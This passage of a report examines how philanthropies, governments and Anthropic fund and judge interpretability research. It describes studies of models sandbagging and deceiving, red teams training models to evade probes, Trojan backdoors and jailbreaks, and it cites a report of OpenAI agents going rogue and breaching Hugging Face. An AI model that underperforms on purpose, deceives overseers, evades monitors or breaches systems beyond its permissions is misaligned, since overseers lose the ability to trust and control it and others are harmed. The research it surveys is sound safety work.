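Applicants who persisted had to plan a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small one by current standards, and test whether it was easier to interpret. Translating part of a model into words would not be enough because, as the funder put it, "matrix multiplications can be described in natural language." The funder preferred applicants who also analysed how much harder it would be to match the abilities of leading models with the new design. An interpretable model that nobody wants to use could still be studied, but it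 would do less to make deployed systems safe.

### After the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy described its call for proposals partly as an experiment to gauge demand for funding. It expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Researchers began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the main deadline was 15 April 2025. Researchers could still apply for some months afterward, but the bar rose as staff moved to other projects.

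The funder's page for the 2025 call does not list the resulting grants, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the starred area received more than the others. They would have to pick the grants out of the general database. It is also unclear how many grantees beat their baselines.

In a recruitment post written around May 2026, the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, said it was putting more effort into creating new organisations. Its staff identify a gap, find someone to fill it, and help that person start quickly. They made this change because they expected powerful AI sooner and were not receiving good applications for many of the gaps. Creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed a call for proposals to free up time. That call may not have been the technical one from 2025, whose main deadline had passed a year earlier.

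The post's examples of needed projects included a scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better technology for monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out. None was an interpretability project, though the post gave only a few examples from what it described as dozens. The reason for the change may still matter to interpretability, because if powerful AI is coming sooner, research that needs decades to become useful loses value compared with research that can help now. Coefficient Giving has not said that it applied this argument to interpretability.

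The same post described a shortage of grantmakers so severe that failing to hire one could leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Interpretability proposals therefore compete for staff time at least as much as for money, and a proposal that takes a specialist weeks to assess uses up scarce staff time even if the grant is small.

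A commenter on the post doubted that money was so hard to give away, and named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some good organisations were trying to diversify their donors or were waiting for a review, and that others could do some good with more money, "but not above our ROI [return on investment] bar on the current margin". This implies that Coefficient Giving compares marginal returns.

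The discussion doesn't cover how high the bar is, what units it is measured in, or how staff estimate the return on a piece of research. Open Philanthropy also didn't define such a bar in the 2025 call or the guide to its research areas. Staff may have an internal definition. The remark was about AI grants in general, so it doesn't show that anyone has calculated a return for interpretability.

### Schmidt Sciences' pilot

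In 2026, Schmidt Sciences opened a pilot programme only for interpretability, with a deadline of 26 May. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years. Unlike Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences chose a single problem, deceptive behaviour by language models. It asked for methods to detect deception, methods to steer models away from it, and practical applications of both.

Schmidt Sciences defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. This definition separates deception from honest mistakes and gives interpretability an obvious role. It also makes projects harder to evaluate, because researchers need to know what a model represents before they can decide whether an answer was deceptive.

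Successful tools would have to work in realistic situations and outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights. Like Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences was interested in negative results, specifically those showing where ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability. A funder that publishes such results could save others from funding the same unsuccessful approach.

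The narrower aim excluded a good deal of work that Open Philanthropy had invited. Improvements to SAEs were out of scope unless the researchers measured the effect on monitoring or steering. General-purpose auditing techniques and research on bringing out a model's full abilities were also out of scope unless they explicitly addressed deception. Researchers could submit proposals on some of these topics to Schmidt Sciences' broader programme on trustworthy AI, which supports research on evaluation and on the oversight of superhuman systems.

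Schmidt Sciences considered interpretability "uniquely promising" for reducing the risks of deception and described supervised probing as the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had seen no proof that probes helped with realistic oversight. The two views are compatible, since the best method on existing tests may still be too unreliable to use in practice. Schmidt Sciences also noted that nobody had a universal detector of deceptive behaviour.

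Staff and outside reviewers were to judge each proposal on its fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness covered only whether the budget was reasonable and well justified for the project's goals. A reviewer could use it to reject an overpriced experiment, but it would not help them decide whether a well-priced project on probes would do more good than a well-priced project on black-box testing.

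Schmidt Sciences said that "signs of meaningful progress" in the pilot might lead to a significantly larger investment, but it did not define those signs. It described its planned meetings with grantees as a way to understand the impact of its funding, not as evaluations.

Applicants were due to hear the outcome in summer 2026. The news list in Schmidt Sciences' *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* includes 28 new fellows in another AI programme but no awards from the interpretability pilot. This is weak evidence that no awards have been made, because a funder can notify grantees well before it announces the awards publicly.

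### Reasons for individual grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which uses donations to make mostly small grants, has published unusually frank reasons for some of its decisions. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported on 141 grants that the fund paid out between May 2023 and March 2024, averaging about $38,000. Two of the grants they discuss in detail funded interpretability work, and the fund managers did not calculate a return for either.

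Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months, as part of two years of support. The stated purpose was to build language-model tools to help alignment researchers. Smith and his collaborators later used SAEs to find interpretable directions in language models. This suggests that the fund was backing a researcher whose plans could change, which makes the return hard to predict from the original proposal.

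Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought that the work on SAEs by independent researchers and by Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023, though he noted that he was not an expert. A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft and strongly disagreed about the independent work. This reviewer thought Anthropic's study, which came out at about the same time, was much more valuable because only it gave enough evidence for other researchers to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

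The disagreement affects estimates of the grant's marginal return. If Anthropic's paper alone would have persuaded other researchers to take up SAEs, the grant added little to that result, however good the research was. The grant may still have had other benefits. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had supported to work on SAEs. To credit the grants for those hires, a donor would need to know whether Anthropic would have hired the researchers anyway.

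The other grant gave $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, who had also received money from the 2021 Open Philanthropy call. They had already done the main research on steering models by adding to their activations and had published it as forum posts. The grant paid for outside writers to help turn the posts into academic papers. The fund managers rated the research highly and hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous. They also wanted to find out whether outside writers could turn posts into papers more cheaply than senior researchers could.

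The managers worried mainly that the grant might do harm, because better steering could make AI products more commercially attractive and so speed up the development of more capable systems. Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision, but wrote that the managers often found this trade-off difficult. By the time of the report, the grant had produced two preprints, and Zhang did not think either had yet appeared in a conference or journal.

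Like Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund sets a bar for proposals, but it has explained more about how that bar moves. The bar rose in late 2022, when less money was available for work on the long-term future, and peaked around September 2023, when the fund itself was short of cash. It then fell to roughly its early 2023 level. The fund could therefore have rejected an interpretability proposal in September 2023 and accepted the same proposal six months later. To show donors where the bar lies, the fund has published descriptions of hypothetical grants that it would narrowly reject. These descriptions show how its managers rank proposals, but they do not put a value on the benefits.

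## What do governments fund, and how do they judge the results?

Governments usually fund interpretability as one of several ways to make AI systems safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has explained in some detail what it wants interpretability to do, but it judges its grants mainly by whether researchers deliver what they agreed to. Two older American programmes measured how well the research worked, one through user studies and the other through scored tests.

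### From testing models to making them safer

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it would evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and help governments, companies and academics share information. The document's examples of possible research included better evaluations and ways to check training data for bias, but not interpretability. The trade association techUK (2024) reported in May 2024 that the institute had hired over 30 technical researchers. The institute's first technical blog post described tests of public models in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

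Interpretability became more prominent at the AI Security Institute in early 2025, when the institute decided to do and fund more research on reducing risks as well as measuring them. Its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists three problems that alignment methods must together solve, including "interpretability for worst-case guarantees".

Training can establish that a model rarely makes mistakes, but rare mistakes may still follow a pattern. Suppose a model gives one bad answer in 10,000. A company can probably catch or tolerate the bad answers if they are scattered at random, but they could be disastrous if they all come when an engineer asks the model to check the company's security. The institute wants to ensure that no such pattern exists.

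The government renamed the institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on security, as techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) explains. The agenda itself came out in May. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk, from cyberattacks to the manipulation of people, along with research on evaluations and on solutions. Interpretability does not have its own section. It comes up under three other headings:

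- **Autonomous systems:** Probes might detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The institute thinks they might do this more cheaply or effectively than other methods, and considers it essential to compare them with black-box methods.
- **Control:** Probes could help monitor AI systems that might be trying to get around their safeguards.
- **Alignment:** Interpretability might help researchers find the situations in which a model would behave maliciously, a problem the institute calls "eliciting bad contexts".

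The institute arrived at the last problem by drafting safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. When a step in the argument lacks evidence, the institute tries to turn that step into a problem for specialists. Interpretability researchers can look for bad contexts without explaining everything a model computes, while others assume that they will succeed and work on the rest of the argument. This makes success easier to recognise than if the goal were simply to understand the model. However, solving one step may be of little use if another step fails.

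When the institute chooses research areas, it considers how severe and widespread a risk could be, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government body is best placed to reduce it. The last consideration resembles neglectedness, since it favours work that others can't easily do. The institute does not say how it weighs these considerations, or how it would choose between two methods for reducing the same risk. It also withholds some of its methods and objectives because they are sensitive.

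### Research on model internals at the institute

By July 2025, the AI Security Institute had a White Box Control Team, which initially concentrated on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. This matters to a government that relies on tests to learn what AI can do. The institute's *Why we're working on white box control* argues that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer, and that sandbagging can look exactly like an honest mistake. Future models might also reason in a form that people cannot read.

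The team told two open models to underperform, then compared probes with an automated monitor that was given only the models' outputs. On fairly simple tasks, the probes worked extremely well on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, while the monitor did poorly.

Both methods got worse with a larger model and harder tasks. When the larger, 70-billion-parameter model worked on a multi-stage coding task, the probes had trouble distinguishing sandbagging from honest errors, which were more common because the task was harder. The probes were also less accurate when this model did simple tasks, and the team did not yet know why. This is discouraging for a tool that the institute hopes to use on much more capable models.

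The institute followed this with an auditing game. A red team trained some models to underperform unless a certain condition was met, and trained others as decoys. It could also give any of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team tried to tell the two groups apart.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that black-box methods had very little success, partly because the red team could train its models to imitate weaker ones very closely. Probes were somewhat effective until the red team used distracting habits to set off false alarms.

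Fine-tuning a sandbagging model on a single correct solution from the test restored its full performance every time. It also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do might therefore not need a probe. The institute still wants to detect sandbagging because a model that does it may be deceptive in other ways. Fine-tuning may also be impractical for open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate, and outside testers often don't have permission to train the model.

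The game had ten models and one blue team, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this is too little to estimate how often any of these methods would detect sandbagging. Researchers tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes trained specifically on sandbagging only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. In its online summary, the institute calls SAEs useful for identifying sandbagging but leaves out this qualification.

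The AI Security Institute now describes sandbagging as a focus of its Model Transparency Team, but the team also does other work. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job listing includes using SAEs and probes to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss, and comparing how easily people can monitor the chain of thought of leading models. Few other organisations could make that comparison, which relies on the institute's access to reasoning from several companies, so it fits the institute's preference for work that suits a government body. The team must therefore divide its time between interpretability and a way of detecting bad behaviour that takes fewer resources.

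### Interpretability in the Alignment Project

The institute's largest grant programme in this area is the Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI. Other companies and philanthropies also contributed, so the total overstates what governments spent.

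More than 800 applicants sought funding in the first round. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applicants. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

Interpretability is one of the Alignment Project's priority research areas. It comes eighth in the list reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, after subjects such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* explains that the list runs roughly from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical, so interpretability's position does not indicate its priority. It adds that areas with more detailed descriptions are not necessarily more important.

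In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute deliberately concentrated on areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Interpretability seems an odd fit for that description because it is one of the largest topics in safety research, though some problems within it may still be neglected. In *Interpretability*, the institute identifies several on which it knows of no earlier work.

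The institute divides the area into four topics. One is lie detection, which also interests Open Philanthropy. A lie detector could help prevent harm and measure how often models deceive people. The institute asks whether every deceptive model would have to use the same internal mechanism, and whether training a model against a lie detector would teach it to evade the detector. It also suggests combining probes with deliberate questioning. The questions would target a particular claim, and the probe may still work if the model lies convincingly.

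The institute also asks whether current methods will work on future models. It mentions the high cost of SAEs and asks whether researchers could get similar value for a fraction of the cost or effort. That is close to asking about the return on the research, but the institute does not define the value or say how to measure it. Another difficulty is that a superhuman system may use concepts that people don't have, so the institute suggests testing SAEs on models that already exceed human ability in a narrow field, such as chess. It also asks whether SAEs would help with models that reason without writing words, since researchers now name features largely from the words that activate them.

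The institute also wants researchers to develop ways to change a model's behaviour from the inside. It says no existing method has proved to be "a reliable, central technique". Possible uses include making a model stop recognising tests and bringing out abilities it is hiding. A simpler approach might be to rewrite the test so that it no longer activates the model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers would still need white-box access to find the wording, but could then use the new test without altering the model.

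The remaining topic is eliciting bad contexts, meaning situations in which a model would misbehave. If researchers could generate them, developers could include them in training, so that fewer situations would be new to the model after release.

There is no breakdown of the £27 million by topic, so the individual awards are the best guide to what it funded. The institute highlights three projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose components communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect its reasoning. A group of economists is studying rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. None of the three projects mainly studies the internal computations of an existing model, although Ganguli was among the researchers Open Philanthropy funded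 for interpretability after its 2021 call.

At least one other grant addresses a problem that the institute lists under interpretability. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen received two years of funding for five researchers to study how models recognise that someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). One of the three leaders, Sahar Abdelnabi, is an author of earlier work on the subject that the institute cites. Researchers can study test awareness through a model's outputs as well as its activations, so the topic alone doesn't show how much of the grant pays for white-box work.

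### How the institute selects and checks projects

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out five criteria for the Alignment Project. Reviewers consider whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver the project with the resources it requests. An innovative project must go beyond small improvements to existing work, and an actionable one must have clear outputs that could help people develop or use AI safely, or inform policy.

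Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a researcher the institute assigns. That researcher does not sit on the panel that assesses the final version. The project's other funders may score proposals by their own criteria, so the five published criteria do not fully explain who receives money.

The budget only has to be reasonable and well justified for the work proposed, as in Schmidt Sciences' test of cost-effectiveness. None of the criteria measures how much benefit a project would bring per pound.

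The institute's smaller Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security generally. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants should propose research that would not happen without the grant, a criterion that bears more directly on the marginal return. Recipients report against financial and non-financial performance metrics, which the institute sets out in each grant agreement.

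Researchers in the Alignment Project normally receive payment monthly, after they have done the work and reported on their milestones. At the end they submit a report on their findings, outputs and impact, and the institute checks whether they achieved all the agreed outcomes. These checks protect public money from researchers who don't do the work. They are less suited to judging the research itself, because a team could deliver everything it promised and still find that its method works less well than prompting. Another team might miss its agreed outcomes because it abandoned its original plan for something much more useful.

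In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The institute has since said, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round's final results can hardly be the reason, since a two-year project that began around the time of the announcement would not finish until 2028.

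### The US AI Action Plan and shared infrastructure

The Alignment Project launched a week after the White House called for similar funding, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. That call came in *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, working with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

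The White House argued that people often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and so makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The argument is about whether the government can rely on AI as well as whether AI is dangerous. By that standard, interpretability could be useful by letting the armed forces use a system they would otherwise have rejected.

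The plan also recommended giving the three fields priority in the next national strategy for AI research. It did not set a budget for this, divide the effort among the fields, or define success. Such a recommendation does not commit money, so agencies still have to set up programmes and find funds for them.

In 2024 the NSF awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by David Bau at Northeastern University. The service runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers inspect and change their activations remotely. Many university groups could not afford to run such models themselves.

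The award is about 16 times the grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Bau's own research. That cost would be hard to justify for a single group's experiments, but it might be worth it for a service for the whole field. Counting the service's users and their papers would overstate the benefit, because some users could have found computing power elsewhere.

### DARPA's user studies

DARPA ran a large programme called Explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. It paid teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to users, such as analysts looking through data or people supervising autonomous machines. Not all of this work was interpretability in the sense of explaining a model's internal computations. An explanation can satisfy a user, or even help with a task, without accurately describing how the model reached its decision.

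DARPA wanted to know whether users liked the explanations, understood the system better, performed tasks better, trusted the system to an appropriate degree, and could correct its mistakes. Teams ran experiments to find out, often comparing people who received explanations with people who saw only the system's decisions.

David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and three colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective. The studies had involved more than 10,000 participants. Users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but did not always do better work with them. Explanations improved performance only when a task was hard enough for the help to matter, and those that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong.

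A funder who measured only satisfaction would therefore have overestimated the benefit. Task performance was a better measure, but DARPA could not use it to decide how much to spend, because nobody had put a value on the improvement or compared it with what the same money could do elsewhere. It is unclear whether the results affected later funding. The White House chose DARPA to lead the programme it proposed in 2025, but cited people's poor understanding of current models as the reason, not XAI's achievements.

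### TrojAI's scored tests

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect Trojans in AI models. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a model might recognise stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow sticker on them. TrojAI's research teams built detectors that examined a trained model and estimated the probability that it contained a Trojan.

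The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the detectors on models that the teams had not seen. Its main score was cross-entropy loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a Trojan, then:

penalty = −ln(*p*) if the model has a Trojan, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean

The score is the average penalty over all the models, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 50% scores about 0.69. One that outputs a 99% probability of a Trojan receives a penalty of only 0.01 if the model has one, but 4.6 if it is clean. A team therefore can't get a good score by reporting that every model has a Trojan.

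Some detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change to the input that would reliably change the model's answer. Others were trained on examples of clean and compromised models to recognize statistical patterns in the weights. The second approach is white-box, but it can work without explaining what the model computes, so a better score did not always mean that researchers understood the models better.

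Detectors did well in some rounds, but the final report on TrojAI also describes unsolved problems. One is that clean models can have "natural" Trojans, which are reactions to trigger-like patterns that nobody planted. A detector that finds such a pattern has found a real weakness, but it loses points if it flags the model as tampered with.

TrojAI's organisers could run the same automated detector on many models, so they could measure error rates in a way that the UK's auditing game could not. The scores let IARPA compare detectors, but they did not show how often real attackers plant Trojans, or whether protecting the training data would be a cheaper way to prevent attacks. A funder deciding whether to pay for more detection research would need to know both. It is unclear how much the scores influenced what US agencies funded next.

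## Why has Anthropic invested so heavily in interpretability?

Anthropic has worked on interpretability since it was founded in 2021. Chris Olah, a co-founder, had already studied the subject at Google and OpenAI, and Amodei writes that the founders made it a central part of the company's direction. Amodei's April 2025 essay is the fullest public statement of the company's reasons for investing in it. By then Anthropic had funded the research for about four years, so he was defending an existing commitment as well as arguing for a larger one. He does not estimate what the research costs or compare its benefits with those of other safety work.

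### The argument of April 2025

Amodei argues that developers can't see why a model behaves as it does, so they can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. They have the same difficulty with misuse, because they can discover jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) only by trial and error. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

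Deception is even harder to rule out, because good behaviour on a test can't prove that a model is honest. In April 2025, Amodei knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in real-world conditions. The case for worrying rested on experiments with somewhat artificial training, and on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both groups. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of such behaviour, which might just persuade companies to slow down. The research could therefore be useful even if it never led to a fix for any model.

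A later event slightly weakens this part of the case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts that in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents went rogue and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could tell that a breach had happened without looking inside a model, though they might need to look inside one to find out why.

Amodei also wants interpretability to act as an independent check on training. He compares it to a test set, the examples that researchers hold back from training to measure what a model has learned. If developers trained a model directly on the findings of interpretability tools, a good result from those tools would no longer be independent evidence that the model was safe. Even consulting the tools too often while adjusting training would gradually leak information from them into the training process. The advice seems sound, but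 it limits how a developer can use the tools it has paid for.

Amodei's optimism rested on recent work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing, and on an exercise in which some teams used interpretability tools to help find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. He said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Developers could then use it as doctors use MRI scans, to check a model before and after each treatment.

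Amodei feared that interpretability might advance too slowly, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Among other things, he proposed restricting chip exports to China, which he believed could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability.

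His dates are loose, but they imply that export controls alone would probably not be enough. Five to ten years from the essay is 2030 to 2035, while a two-year delay would only move powerful AI from 2027 to 2029. The research would also have to speed up, which is why he wanted more people and money in the field immediately.

A funder could use the same dates to justify the opposite decision. If powerful AI is two years away and a reliable scanner is five years away, it may be better to fund methods that will be ready in time. Amodei replies that the race is not all-or-nothing, because every advance improves people's ability to find problems. His evidence for this claim about marginal returns was limited, and he concedes that "there's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Google DeepMind's interpretability team later gave less priority to the ambitious kind of research he was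 defending.

Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and that many of the most effective safety techniques, such as filtering a model's responses, don't require looking inside the model. In his view, people judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions, without fully understanding their internals. This objection is strong where a filter can recognise the harm in an output, but weaker where a deceptive model produces work that looks fine, such as code with a well-hidden flaw. Amodei 's greatest worry is deception of this kind.

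### The appeal to rivals and the commercial case

Amodei encouraged other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to invest more in interpretability. He also appealed to their self-interest by saying that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that highly value explanations.

Amodei's challenge to rivals was clever, since Anthropic would gain customers if they did nothing and the field would gain researchers if they responded. But it is poor evidence that interpretability gives Anthropic a commercial advantage. Amodei did not estimate how much business Anthropic could win or how much research it would take. Even in mortgage assessment, his best example, lenders would have to turn an account of a model's features and circuits into an explanation that satisfied the law. VentureBeat says interpretable models could reduce the long-term costs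 of debugging and auditing, but gives no figures.

Anthropic has also given away some of its interpretability work, including its circuit-tracing software. It can still keep its advantage, because outsiders can't use the software on Claude without the model's weights. Any commercial benefit would come mainly from what Anthropic can do with its own models.

Anthropic had other interests in the argument. Amodei suggested that governments require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought this would show which developers were behaving more responsibly, and Anthropic, with one of the largest interpretability teams, could expect to compare well. He also used the essay to advertise jobs on that team. These interests don't make his reasoning wrong, but they are a reason to trust his admission of a gap more than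 his confidence about the timetable.

### The 2027 goal

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and aimed to reach the point where it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He allowed five to ten years for a similar goal, an MRI for AI, which he described as a checkup with a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues. He did not explain why the 2027 target was so much sooner. Anthropic may have set a goal it did not expect to reach on time, or the goal may have been for less advanced models.

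To test whether it has met its goal of detecting most model problems, Anthropic would first have to decide what counts as the full set of problems. Nobody has a complete list for a real model. Researchers can plant problems in a model and count how many an investigator finds, but the result is informative only if the planted problems resemble those that arise in ordinary training. Anthropic would also have to decide whether a tendency to flatter users counts as much as a tendency to sabotage their work.

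"Reliably" could mean at least two things. Suppose one method always finds six out of ten kinds of problem and never finds the other four, while another has a 60% chance of finding any kind of problem on each attempt. Both detect 60% of problems in one attempt, but three independent attempts with the second method would find about 94%, while repeating the first would find nothing new.

A testable goal would also need a limit on false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suspicious patterns in a model are real problems. A method that flags 90% of the real problems and 10% of the harmless patterns would raise 116 alarms, only 18 of them correct. That might be acceptable if checking an alarm takes a minute, but not if it takes a week.

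The number of trials also matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a result in roughly the right form, though for an automated audit of behaviour. Without human help, the audit identified the concerning behaviour in seven out of ten cases where researchers had instructed a model to act oddly. With so few trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the audit might miss more than half of such problems.

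Anthropic could meet the 2027 goal and still get little for its money, because the goal does not require interpretability to find anything that cheaper methods miss. A measure of the benefit would be:

added detections = (problems found with behavioural tests and interpretability combined) − (problems found with behavioural tests alone)

Suppose researchers plant 100 problems, and behavioural tests find 70 while interpretability finds 60. If all 60 are among the 70, interpretability finds nothing new, but if 20 of them are new, it raises the total to 90.

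Anthropic does not appear to have defined the goal more precisely or reported its progress towards it. The closest it has come is in the February risk report, where it says that mechanistic interpretability can't yet give a full account of a model's goals and reasoning. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in humans. To argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not hiding dangerous goals, Anthropic therefore combined several kinds of evidence, including the model's training, its similarity to earlier models and its mistakes on complex tasks.

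For that assessment, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think they were likely to have caught misalignment that appeared only in contexts they had not studied. This is a serious limitation, because the UK's AI Security Institute wants interpretability partly to find the unusual situations in which a model would misbehave.

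Several person-weeks is also a small part of the staff time Anthropic puts into interpretability. The outside estimate of 40 staff, which may include some other safety researchers, would come to nearly 2,000 person-weeks a year. The team contributes to assessments in other ways, such as steering models so that they are less likely to recognise tests, but most of its time presumably goes into research and tools. Anthropic's investment therefore seems to depend much more on what it expects interpretability to become than on what an investigation currently adds to a release.

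### The alignment goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic made a more modest commitment with a firmer deadline. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets public safety goals, partly to make departments coordinate their work. The alignment goal, with a target date of 1 October 2026, was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

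Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes the original wording, dated 19 February. The company promised to continue its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, and to "ensure that it makes use of both interpretability and non-interpretability techniques". It was more cautious about the benefit, saying only that it would "aim" to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

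Anthropic had "high confidence" that it could achieve the other parts of the goal but only "moderate confidence" about interpretability. One reason was that there might not be enough time to apply the techniques to a new model before its release. Findings that arrive after release can't inform the decision to release the model, though they can still help a developer repair or withdraw it.

Unlike the 2027 goal, this one called for a comparison with behavioural methods. It did not set a threshold, so a single finding that behavioural tests had missed might have counted as "meaningful signal". A July revision clarified when Anthropic had to update the public Constitution but did not change the wording on interpretability.

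In its self-assessment, published on 19 October 2026, Anthropic said that interpretability methods had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and that "evidence produced using interpretability is featured in all recent system cards". This suggests that the company kept its promise to use both kinds of technique and, since it publishes a system card with each release, that researchers finished at least some of the interpretability work in time. But the evidence may only have confirmed what behavioural tests had already found. Anthropic did not say how often interpretability had revealed something new, or whether it had met the aim of adding meaningful signal.

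Anthropic was more specific that day about other work under the same alignment goal. It had begun checking a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution, and found that this caught nothing its existing reviews had missed. It judged the marginal return too low to keep doing the check routinely.

Anthropic had also promised to build an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete.

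An equally clear result would be harder to get for interpretability, because testers can see whether a jailbreak works but nobody knows how many hidden problems a new model has. Anthropic could get around part of this difficulty by planting problems in a model, as it already does to test its assessments, and reporting how many its investigators find with and without interpretability tools. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not used planted problems to test its alignment arguments as extensively as it had intended, though it did not say that this was why it lacked a figure.

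Anthropic then retired the alignment goal, saying it wanted more time to consider "which goals are most effective for alignment". The archive labels three other goals "Completed" and this one "Retired". Anthropic explicitly renewed only one part of the goal, the promise to keep the public Constitution up to date. In the roadmap, the company still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could be as soon as early 2027. The roadmap no longer contains a dated commitment to use interpretability in these audits.

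Anthropic called interpretability methods important in the same announcement that retired the goal, so the retirement should not be read as a retreat from interpretability. But it leaves outsiders without a public target for judging the work. Anthropic wrote the goal, assessed its own performance and decided when to drop the goal, and it has an interest in presenting its safety research as successful. It also redacts parts of the public roadmap, but employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the full version, so a measure of added value could exist internally.

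Anthropic does publish information that counts against it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports but concluded that the August 2026 edition revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. This willingness to disclose makes the admissions about interpretability in February's report more credible.

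### Goodfire and its investors

Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, an outside interpretability company that builds tools for understanding and changing AI models. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first funding round in August 2024. Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led the round, said it was backing Goodfire to lead a "critical layer of the AI stack". Goodfire claimed that its methods could reduce the need for expensive retraining and for trial and error with prompts, savings that a customer could in principle measure.

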